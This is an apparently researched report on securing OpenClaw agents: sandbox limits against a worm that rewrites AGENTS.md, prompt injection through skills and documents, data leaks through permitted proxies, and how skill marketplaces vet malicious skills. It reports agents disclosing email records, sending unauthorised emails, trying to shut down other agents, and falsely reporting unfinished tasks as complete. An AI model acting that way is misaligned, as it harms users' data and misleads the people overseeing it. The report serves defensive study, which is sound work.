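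A sandbox may not stop a worm from editing AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's documentation describes three settings for the workspace, the folder that contains this file. By default, the tools work in a separate folder. The operator can instead let them read the real workspace, or both read and change it. With the last setting, an edit to AGENTS.md changes the real file even though the tools run in a container. *AgentWorm* reports no test of a writable workspace, but nothing in such a sandbox would block the first stage, so persistence could return to roughly the 79% that the worm achieved without controls.

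Writable workspaces are not unusual. *Docker Sandbox* uses one, and so do OpenClaw's own example configurations for sandboxes on remote machines. In those examples, the agent's changes stay on the remote machine and last until the operator recreates the sandbox. OpenClaw also supports OpenShell, a sandbox service that by default copies changes back to the operator's computer after each command.

Operators have a good reason to let an agent write to its workspace, because otherwise it can't update its long-term notes or save a finished report there. As a compromise, Wang and Zheng's tool captures the agent's changes so that the operator can preview them before keeping or discarding them. Tracekit Box similarly collects the changes to a project, checks them file by file, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files. An operator could use either approach to keep the report and discard the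 edit to AGENTS.md. A fixed rule would be safer than a person's judgement, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's records.

A sandbox's protection also depends on how long its container lasts. *AgentWorm* describes a container that disappears when the session ends, but the default in OpenClaw's documentation is one container per agent, so files from one session could still be there in a later one. The documentation and *AgentWorm* also use different names for the sandbox setting, which suggests that the feature changed after the test. An operator who wants every session to start clean should choose one container per session and check that old files are gone.

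The zero may also miss some executions, because the researchers looked for files that the payload would leave on the host's disk. If a sandboxed agent ran the payload inside its container, those files would have stayed there, and the trial would have counted as a failed attack. This could well have happened, because in the researchers' example of an infection without a sandbox, the victim ran the payload as soon as it had accepted the worm, before any restart. The container would still have limited the damage.

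Most importantly for other agents, the sandbox doesn't stop messages within a session. *AgentWorm* measured propagation by sending the victim a harmless message in a new channel, where the agent had nothing to pass on if the worm's text had never reached AGENTS.md. But until the original session ends, the attacker's message stays in the model's input, and the agent can repeat it to everyone in the chat. In Zha and Wang's experiment, a worm that couldn't write to files still spread through messages.

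A sandbox that discards all changes when a session ends shortens an infection but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The reproduction number is the average number of new agents that one compromised agent infects before it is cleaned. Suppose an infected agent messages three others before its session ends, and each has a 50% chance of catching the worm. The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the outbreak grows. If the session ends after one message, the number falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has measured these figures for sandboxed OpenClaw agents, but shorter sessions should help, especially in busy group chats.

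### What a sound sandbox lets through

Even if the boundary holds, the workspace is safe and the keys are in a proxy, a steered agent can still misuse the tools its operator gave it. Maiti summarises several such cases from Shapira and colleagues' study. One agent disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. Another followed malicious instructions in a shared online document, then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from the chat server and send unauthorised emails. A sandbox around the shell would have made no difference, because the agents acted through ordinary email and chat tools and didn't need to leave the sandbox.

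Maiti concludes that the company's defences cover all eleven attacks in that study, but only matched each attack to a control and did not repeat the attacks. Some of the matches are weak. For example, Maiti relies on egress control to stop an attack in which an agent sent a damaging message to its whole mailing list. Egress control would block an unknown mail server, but the operations agents can use Slack and Telegram, so an attacker could have them send the same message there.

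Data can also leave through a permitted address. An outside researcher reported such a case to Anthropic. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was permitted. A malicious file in the workspace led Claude to upload other files to that service, but into the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now compares permitting an address to granting a capability, because the agent gains every function available there, including any the operator never thought about.

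Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's token. Wang and Zheng also argue for finer rules, and their tool can limit an agent to certain kinds of request and certain pages of a site. To apply such rules, the proxy has to read encrypted traffic, so programs in the sandbox must trust a special certificate. Tracekit Box reads the traffic only for some addresses. Ghosh states that it controls whom the agent may talk to but not what the agent says.

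Finer rules help least on a forum. Marta's forum agent has to reach Moltbook, log in with its own account and post text that strangers can read. A post that contains a stolen password uses the same address, account and function as a post about gardening. Egress control can stop the agent from sending the password to another server, but not from posting it on the forum. The agent is safe from this kind of theft mainly because Marta gave it nothing worth stealing.

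Sandboxes also don't stop agents from sending each other false information. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) put OpenClaw and two other agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and let them talk on a shared chat server. They built it to show that gVisor could run such a system. In this setup, an attacker who steers one agent can't use it to open another agent's files, but can make it lie to the others.

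A false report can do damage if another agent acts on it. Suppose a steered agent falsely reports that it has finished a backup, and a second agent then deletes the originals to free up space. The second agent stays within its sandbox and uses a permission its operator meant it to have. It could avoid the mistake by checking that the backup exists. False reports can occur without an attacker, since some of Shapira and colleagues' agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. Anthropic also warns that attackers gain a new route for prompt injection if an agent trusts another agent's report more than a tool's raw output.

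Such damage is hard to trace afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a steered agent sends data out through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Tracekit Box signs a record of every connection and file change that crosses the boundary, and does so in a place the agent can't reach. The operator could use this record to find out which addresses the agent contacted and when. But the signature proves only that nobody has altered the record, so the operator still has to work out which of the permitted requests did the harm.

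## How is a skill vetted before an agent runs it?

A sandbox limits what a malicious skill can do once an agent has loaded it. Vetting is meant to stop the skill before the marketplace lists it or the operator installs it.

Skills are harder to check than ordinary software packages because they can do harm without malicious code. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) points out that an agent can obey a line of text without executing any code. Suppose Marta installs a skill that sorts receipts. Its one page of instructions tells the agent to file each receipt by month and send a copy to a backup address. If that address belongs to a thief, the instructions alone are enough to steal her receipts.

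*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill gives the agent no new permissions but lets the skill direct how the agent uses the ones it already has. The marketplace therefore has to judge a skill without knowing how much authority it will have.

An action that is normal in one skill can be alarming in another. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that running commands and using the network makes sense for a skill that deploys software but not for one that processes documents. Well-meaning skills can also be dangerous. OpenClaw mentions some that direct an agent to a command-line tool that can wipe a live system if the agent picks the wrong option.

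### From the publisher's name to a test run

The easiest check is on the publisher rather than the skill. A marketplace can require an established account, reserve brand names for their owners, and ban people who publish malware. These checks make impersonation harder, but they can't show that a publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the account. In June 2026, ClawHub had to deal with scope squatting, in which outsiders publish under official-looking names, according to *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026). DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an automatically generated brief, reports that there were 23 such skills, with no evidence of malicious code in them.

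A skill's popularity is a poor substitute for knowing who published it. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, signs of malice were somewhat rarer among ClawHub's most downloaded skills, but they showed no trend with star ratings on another marketplace, skillsmp.

Next, the marketplace can compare a skill's files with known malware. The scanning service VirusTotal combines results from about seventy antivirus engines and web-reputation services, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Looking up a known file takes almost no effort. But the receipt skill contains no infected file, so it would pass unless the backup address already had a bad reputation.

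Pattern rules can also catch new malware, because they search for techniques rather than known files. Typical rules look for code that reads stored passwords, downloads and runs a program, or hides text. They took less than a second per skill in Ou and colleagues' tests, but they can't determine whether an action is justified, so someone has to review the results. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector in its rules-only mode on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They checked all 276 serious warnings by hand and found nothing malicious.

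A language model can judge whether a skill's actions fit its purpose. For example, it might flag a skill that sorts receipts but also sends copies of them elsewhere. This check takes several seconds to several minutes per skill, and the verdict can vary. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) reports that model-based scanners judge differently when the underlying model changes. Even with the same scanner, Pandey and colleagues got the same verdict in only 84% of 89 repeat scans.

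The reviewing model also reads text written by the attacker, so a skill could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewer. ClawHub guards against this by also checking skills with pattern rules. According to the audit page for *Openclaw Sec*, a security skill, ClawHub marked it for review because the rules had found signs of prompt injection, even though the model had judged it benign.

Another method is to run the skill in a sandbox and observe it. Pandey and colleagues did this with all but three of 6,309 skills. An agent used each skill while the sandbox recorded programs, tool calls and network connections, and in most cases a model from another company then assessed the record. This can reveal an upload that the instructions don't mention, but one session uses only part of a skill. About half of the skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so during the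 test. Some contained a setup script that would change the agent's persistent configuration, but the test agent never ran it because no instruction mentioned it.

Reading skills and running them flagged mostly different threats. Of the 336 skills flagged, only 11 were flagged by both methods. Test runs are also expensive, and Pandey and colleagues give the cost of scanning as one reason for using a sample.

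A person can weigh evidence that automated checks misinterpret. Pandey and colleagues' reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had judged benign, looking for threats it had missed. They found none, which suggests that at most about 2.1% of the benign verdicts were wrong (roughly 3/140, at 95% confidence). Reviewers can make mistakes too. One reported that a skill was collecting a device's fingerprint, but the supposed fingerprint was a random identifier generated on the device.

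Reading every file would take staff too long at a marketplace that receives thousands of skill versions a day, so ClawHub's staff mostly handle disputes. In one month of 2026 they closed more than 700 moderation issues. OpenClaw reports that about 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the automated checks had wrongly flagged.

### Signing and fixed versions

These checks apply only to the version of a skill that someone checked. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added code that steals credentials later. An operator can guard against this by pinning a version, which means installing only the version that passed the audit and updating only after another audit. But a pinned skill also misses security fixes until someone audits the update.

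A digital signature shows who signed a package and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the package is safe, because a malicious skill can also have a valid signature. The installing software also has to check the signature. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) lists a flaw that let OpenClaw install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing checks on whether the files had changed.

Pinning a skill's version and signing it don't protect against changes outside the package. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm demonstrated this in June by publishing a harmless-looking skill that linked to further content. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the content behind the link. A pinned version would have kept the same link, and a signature on the skill would still have been valid.

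Outside software packages create a similar gap. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared such packages, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one. A new version of a package can therefore make a skill malicious without any action by the skill's author. A marketplace could reduce this risk by requiring skills to include their instructions in full and to pin every package they use to an exact version.

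### How ClawHub's checks developed

ClawHub began screening skills after security researchers reported malicious campaigns in February 2026, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Before that, it relied mainly on account requirements and user reports. Under rules from around that time, ClawHub automatically hid a skill after more than three people reported it. This gave little protection to the first people who installed a malicious skill, since someone had to notice the problem before reporting it.

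OpenClaw's partnership with VirusTotal, announced that February, added automatic scans. ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and computed its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If VirusTotal had no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploaded the archive. VirusTotal then scanned it for malware and had a Gemini model examine the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approved skills that the model judged benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescanned active skills daily, in case an earlier verdict had become outdated.

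ClawHub later gave more weight to its own review. In a ClawHub audit from March, GPT-5 mini classed a skill as benign (ClawHub, 2026). By May, according to a copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, ClawHub no longer hid a skill on the verdict of VirusTotal's model alone. It had also given its own pattern rules more power, so if they classed one skill as malicious, ClawHub hid everything from the same publisher until an administrator lifted the hold.

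In June, OpenClaw announced a redesign with NVIDIA in which an OpenAI Codex agent judges each skill. The agent uses the results of three scanners (ClawHub's pattern rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector), along with the skill's origin and moderation history. For any pair of scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, although OpenClaw had expected substantial overlap. It attributes this to the scanners looking for different things. For example, VirusTotal recognises known malware, while SkillSpector looks for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions.

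### The pipeline in autumn 2026

By late September, ClawHub had also added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent Zhuque Lab. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, combines evidence from SkillSpector, A.I.G and VirusTotal with pattern-rule results and the publisher's explanations. ClawScan mainly checks whether the skill's name, description, requested authority and contents are consistent with one another. A skill that needs a password can pass if that need is disclosed and the password serves the skill's stated purpose.

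The audit gives each skill one of these statuses:

| Status | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first, though the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a serious concern, so take extra care |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending or Error | There is no completed audit |

A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. In OpenClaw's example, a publishing skill has the status "Review" and medium risk because it can act through the operator's account, even though nothing suggests bad intent.

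If the scanners class a version as malicious, ClawHub blocks it, and the publisher can download the results, fix the skill and submit a new version. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says severe findings can put a publisher on hold, which may hide existing listings and initially hide new ones. ClawHub also checks daily for patterns of abuse. If a publisher crosses a threshold, ClawHub can automatically send a warning and later impose a penalty, possibly a ban. Banned publishers can appeal.

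"Review" and "Warn" leave the decision to whoever installs the skill. This protects a careful person more than it protects an agent that installs skills by itself. In March, agents with ClawHub's second most downloaded skill could do this.

It is unclear whether every skill must pass the audit before people can install it. OpenClaw said in June that each version went through the checks before publication. But Pandey and colleagues, who scanned ClawHub skills in July and August, found no mention of a mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. The "Pending" status also suggests that some listings may appear before their audits finish, so operators should wait for the result.

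*Openclaw Sec* states that ClawScan doesn't execute skills, so its verdict relies on reading them. Signing was still only a proposal in June. ClawHub attaches a Skill Card to each skill that records its publisher, origin, abilities and audit findings, but without a signature, an operator has no independent way to detect later changes to the card.

### SkillProbe: several agents compare words with code

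Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, divide the review among several agents with different roles. They were especially interested in skills whose code does more than their documentation admits, and in skills that become dangerous in combination. An audit has three phases:

1. Several checkers look for malicious code, vulnerable packages and unreasonable permissions. If any one of them objects strongly enough, the skill is blocked.
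2. One agent lists the abilities described in the documentation, and another lists those in the code. Each ability is a pair of a resource and a type of access, such as files and reading. A third agent compares the lists.
3. Further agents label what a skill passes to other skills and what it accepts from them. Nine rules identify dangerous pairs, such as a skill that passes on unchecked text from outside and one that runs the text it receives as a command.

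In the second phase, SkillProbe compares the abilities a skill declares with those found in its code. If a skill declares only that it reads receipts but its code also uploads them, SkillProbe reports under-declaration. It also recognises exact matches, over-declaration (the code lacks some declared abilities), and skills whose code both has undeclared abilities and lacks declared ones.

The labels in the third phase greatly reduce the number of checks. Testing every combination of *N* skills would take on the order of 2<sup>*N*</sup> checks, while matching each skill's labels against the rules takes on the order of *N* times the number of rules. However, SkillProbe can find only combinations that its rules describe.

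Guo and colleagues used SkillProbe to compare eight models on ClawHub's twenty most downloaded skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 45% of them for further review, while GPT-5.2-Codex flagged 5%. The average audit took between 18.5 and 282 seconds, depending on the model. The study doesn't report SkillProbe's accuracy because it didn't include skills already known to be malicious or harmless, so it's unclear whether Sonnet found real problems or was too cautious.

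In a larger test of 2,500 popular skills, SkillProbe approved 9.9% without findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and marked the remaining 30.4% for review. Guo and colleagues say that more than 90% failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% approved with minor findings.

They also conclude that the 499 skills with dangerous combination patterns form a single connected network. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the network links any two skills that share a type of risk. Two skills that could both leak data would be linked even if neither ever passed anything to the other.

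### SkillLite: evidence for a small model

SkillLite is designed for models small enough to run on an operator's own hardware, so that private code doesn't have to go to an outside service. Small models tend to miss malicious details scattered across a package. Ou and colleagues therefore collect the evidence before asking the model for a verdict:

1. Conventional programs search every file for security-relevant behaviour, such as reading passwords or contacting outside addresses.
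2. The model reads the skill's main instructions and lists its purpose and the abilities it should need.
3. SkillLite combines each finding with the surrounding text or code and sets it against that purpose.
4. The model decides whether each behaviour is necessary, whether there is an innocent explanation, and whether actions that seem harmless separately are harmful together.

Ou and colleagues tested SkillLite on three collections of labelled skills. The table compares its results on two of them with those of two scanners that ClawHub uses. One collection, MalSkillBench, contains 7,944 skills. The other has 299 harmless skills and 157 malicious ones, which were found in public marketplaces and whose behaviour researchers had confirmed.

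| Collection and scanner | Correct verdicts (%) | Malicious skills missed (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench: SkillSpector, rules only | 64 | 52 | 21 | 0.3 |
| MalSkillBench: A.I.G | 84 | 9 | 23 | 97 |
| MalSkillBench: SkillLite | 91 | 13 | 5 | 27 |
| Marketplaces: SkillSpector, rules only | 62 | 84 | 14 | 0.4 |
| Marketplaces: A.I.G | 85 | 13 | 17 | 94 |
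| Marketplaces: SkillLite | 88 | 26 | 5 | 19 |

SkillLite had the most correct verdicts, but A.I.G missed fewer malicious skills. Of the 157 malicious skills from public marketplaces, SkillLite missed about 41 and A.I.G about 20, so an operator who can read many warnings might prefer A.I.G. Ou and colleagues ran A.I.G with the same small model as SkillLite where possible. A stronger model might do better, so the comparison doesn't show how well A.I.G works on ClawHub.

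On the third collection, SkillTrustBench, SkillLite classified 96% of skills correctly and missed 4% of the malicious ones. It missed 71% of them when Ou and colleagues removed the step that works out a skill's purpose. The model apparently needed a description of that purpose to classify an action as malicious. This also helps explain the misses on real skills, where the harmful behaviour often seemed to fit the stated purpose. Marta's receipt skill could get through too, because a backup is a plausible feature.

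### Profiling what a skill can do

In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues proposed that a marketplace's audit determine what a skill could make an agent do, as well as whether its author means harm. The marketplace would read the whole package and produce a profile that lists each ability, the evidence for it and any uncertainty. The assessor would sign the profile and tie it to one version of the skill.

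One example is a hypothetical skill that uploads reports. Its profile lists running a shell command, reading a file, using a password-like token and sending data to an outside service. These actions don't prove bad intent, but they give an operator reason to check how sensitive the reports are, what the token permits and where the data goes. The operator could also use the profile to set up a sandbox that lets the skill send data only to the necessary destination.

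The current specification for skills has a field called allowed-tools, which lists the tools an agent may use without asking for confirmation. Despite the field's name, a skill in at least one major agent can still use every other tool, subject to the usual confirmation prompts. If a skill lists only file reading, the agent may still run shell commands on its behalf.

The field also doesn't reliably describe what a skill can do. Skill authors fill it in, nobody checks it against the package, and it can't express access to passwords or environment variables (settings that often contain keys). Only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable headers used it, and 59% of those could do more than they listed. Listing too much can be worse, because it removes confirmation prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

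The profiles would cover many skills that a scan for malicious intent doesn't flag. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,306 skills with benign verdicts as high or critical in exposure, compared with 315 that their scanner had flagged as suspicious or malicious. They suggest reading by hand only the skills with dangerous combinations of abilities. In their sample, 397 skills could both reach credentials and send data out, and 628 met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, which is few enough for a marketplace to review.

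However, Pandey and colleagues haven't built the system for issuing profiles or tested whether people would make better decisions with them. Their measurements come from a scanner run by Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. A profile would also be less informative for skills that can use a shell, because a shell gives access to most of the other abilities.

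### Who checks the auditor?

A marketplace is in the best position to act on an audit because it can examine a skill at submission, compare it with the publisher's earlier uploads, and block it for everyone. But it also benefits from a large catalogue and decides how much checking to pay for. For example, Anthropic opened its marketplace of Claude add-ons to small companies in February 2026 but scans the add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Anthropic tells other customers to read the code themselves.

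Outside auditors can find malicious skills that a marketplace has missed, but they usually can't remove them. Unit 42 identified five that ClawHub had left available between February and May. It had to report them to ClawHub, and OpenClaw then deleted them and banned the accounts.

Outside auditors can also disagree with one another. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) rated a security-scanning skill connected with Tencent as safe, and noted that it disclosed which data it sent to Tencent. Mondoo criticised the same skill for putting an advertisement for a Tencent service in every report and for activating in unrelated conversations about security. The two may have examined different versions, but they also seem to have judged the skill by different standards. Many outside auditors sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise danger.

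Outsiders can inspect some of ClawHub's vetting. In June, OpenClaw published the scan results for 67,453 skill versions. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is an open-source tool that runs several scanners and passes their results to a model for a verdict. It includes a ClawHub profile, so an outsider can audit a skill with a similar setup and compare the verdict with ClawHub's.

OpenClaw uses SkillTrustBench as the tool's default benchmark, which is less independent. Tencent Zhuque Lab developed it with a university research group and also supplies ClawHub's A.I.G scanner. This doesn't appear to have given A.I.G an obvious advantage, since it scored 85% on the benchmark in Ou and colleagues' tests, while SkillLite scored 96%. An independent collection of skills would still be a better test.

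Outsiders learn less about faults in the marketplace itself. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, ClawHub doesn't normally disclose flaws in its hosted service, which includes scanning and moderation, unless there is evidence of real harm to users or they need to take action. An outsider can therefore challenge the verdict on a skill but may never learn that a fault temporarily weakened the checks.

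## How many malicious skills does vetting catch?

Researchers can't work out what share of malicious skills a marketplace catches without knowing how many there are, and published estimates for early 2026 range from about one skill in 600 to one in six. Tests with labelled skills don't settle the question either. Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another, although the settings and the skills differed.

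### The ClawHavoc campaign

The highest estimates come from a single campaign on ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware, a team that tracks malicious software packages, found that attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered programs that steal data from macOS and Windows computers. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one malicious skill that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher identified it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day.

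The security company Koi, which named the campaign ClawHavoc, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. Bitdefender, another security company, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills.

These three figures all come from security vendors, which aren't fully independent of one another because Unit 42's parent company now sells Koi's software. But OpenSourceMalware, Snyk and Unit 42 all traced malicious skills to the same server, so there is little doubt that the campaign was real and large.

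### Six studies

Other teams examined more skills or counted something different. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covers several marketplaces, including ClawHub. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched two other registries for vulnerabilities. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the same two registries a month later and counted only skills they could confirm as malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, judged ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language models. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries.

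| Study | Skills examined | Date | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (vendor figure) | 2,857 on ClawHub | Around 1 February 2026 | Company audit | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| Snyk (vendor figure) | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Early February 2026 | Automated scan, then manual review | Skills with a critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Snyk (vendor figure) | The same | The same | The same | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 (1.9%) |
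| Liu and colleagues, first study | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | December 2025 | Pattern rules and language models | Skills with a vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, follow-up | 98,380 on the same two registries | January 2026 | Pattern rules, test runs and manual review | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 (0.16%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Early 2026 | Audit against a list of risks | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
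| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | By March 2026 | Automated detector, then manual review | Confirmed malicious skills | 400 (0.27%) |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap arises because some studies count vulnerable skills and others count malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* classes a skill as vulnerable if it installs a software package without fixing its version, even if the skill's developer was careless rather than hostile. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish carelessness from malice. They also report that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. The follow-up, on the same registries a month later, confirmed malice in about one-thirtieth of that share.

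In the follow-up, pattern rules and a language model flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched for signs of malicious behaviour, such as attempts to send the passwords out. This left 762 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 157 of them as malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and security testing programs.

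Headlines can also exaggerate what a study found. The headline announcing Snyk's (2026) study mentions 1,467 malicious payloads, about nineteen times the 76 that Snyk confirmed. The larger number is 36.8% of the sample. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the same percentage for skills with mostly minor flaws, such as API keys left in the code, so the headline seems to have counted flaws as payloads.

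The follow-up's 0.16% is a lower bound, and the true rate could be much higher. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers reviewed a tenth of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% turned out to be attacks that needed several sessions. If that share held for all the unconfirmed skills, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise to 0.24%. Another 93% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The study doesn't establish how many of those triggers were malicious, but if all of them were, the rate would be about 4%.

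The registries differ too. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, 44% of ClawHub's skills contained scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found that the odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high in skills with scripts. ClawHub may also attract more attackers because OpenClaw agents often have access to their operators' accounts.

Finally, a few busy attackers can change the rate within days. One group published 54% of the 157 skills in the follow-up. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% of them to two accounts. The rate also depends on the size of the marketplace. Koi's 341 skills were 12% of ClawHub in early February but would have been 0.5% of its catalogue in June.

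Removals lower the measured rate of malicious skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills because their repositories had disappeared, and malicious skills are probably overrepresented among those. The registries also deleted all 157 skills from the follow-up, so an audit a month later would have found none of them.

Later totals don't resolve the disagreement. Guo and colleagues cite a report by the security company Antiy of 1,184 malicious skills in one campaign. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report by the security company Acronis. Both totals are vendor figures, and they don't give a rate without the number of skills examined.

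### Reading a skill with its repository

A scanner usually judges a skill without looking at the project it belongs to, which can produce many false alarms. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords looks suspicious on its own but may be normal in a project for managing cloud servers.

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it had checked. On skills.sh, a scanner from the company Socket flagged only 3.8%. Even on the same skills, scanners rarely agreed on which to flag. Of 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners had all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

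The researchers then sampled 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based check had rated a skill as a serious risk and they could download the GitHub repository. A language model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of its files, and judged whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but the share of flagged skills that were malicious could be higher than 0.52%, because the model read only a small part of each repository. Two people checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, but with so few, up to about 15% of the flagged cases could be malicious. The researchers excluded ClawHub's skills from this step because ClawHub doesn't link them to GitHub repositories, so the result doesn't cover the marketplace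 that ClawHavoc attacked.

An attacker can also pass a check like this by hiding a malicious skill in a copy of an honest project, as one did in July. Still, the check cost only about one US cent per skill, so a marketplace could use it to decide which warnings a person should read first.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform in a marketplace with 100,000 skills if the share that are malicious matched the rate from Liu and colleagues' follow-up or Koi's rate.

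| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills caught | 152 | 11,400 |
| Malicious skills missed | 8 | 600 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 4,992 | 4,400 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 3% | 72% |

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then the share of flagged skills that are malicious is

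*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious can therefore vary widely. During ClawHavoc, an operator would have been right to assume that a flagged skill was malicious. At the lower rate, 97 of 100 warnings would be false alarms, and operators who noticed this might start to ignore all warnings.

A clean result is more useful at the lower rate, where only about one in 12,000 skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 140 at the higher rate. If Marta installed twenty random skills that had passed, her chance of getting at least one malicious one would be about 0.2% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher rate. Without the scanner, those chances would be 3% and 92%.

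For half of the warnings to be correct at the lower rate, the scanner would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.15%. This appears possible. The *MalSkills* detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. The other 220 amount to a false alarm rate of about 0.15%. However, nobody reviewed all the skills that passed, so how many malicious skills it missed is unknown.

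### How scanners did in tests

Tests on labelled skills can measure both how often vetting misses malicious skills and how often it flags harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) took its test skills from different sources than the skills used to train its own detector. *SkillSentry* (2026) tested a new scanner that runs each skill and looks for harmful effects. The scanner then checks whether a harmful effect disappears when the skill is off and whether the advertised task needs that effect.

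| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, without a language model | 91 | 55 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, with a language model | 85 | 67 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local analysis only | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, rules only | 0 | 0.6 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify, offline | 25 | 50 |
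| *SkillSentry* | SkillSentry | 96 | 4 |

Except for SkillSentry, these scanners either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged at least half of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* also trained a simple classifier that looks only at words, which caught 96% of the malicious skills but flagged 62% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector can use a language model, and ClawHub combines it with other scanners, so its result of zero here is weak evidence of how well ClawHub's full audit works.

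SkillSentry's result is much better, but its developers ran the test themselves. Even at this accuracy, only about one warning in 28 would be correct if 0.16% of skills were malicious. *SkillGate* (2026) also tested two other scanners on 1,500 harmless files. At their most favourable settings, one wrongly flagged 17% of the files and the other 50%.

A scanner's ranking can depend heavily on which malicious skills are used to test it. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on their full collection but at the top on only the malicious skills found in public, with a 66-percentage-point difference in its catch rate. Most of the public skills came from one campaign that antivirus engines already recognised. The full collection is more varied, but the researchers generated more than four fifths of its malicious skills themselves, so it doesn't represent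 what attackers usually publish.

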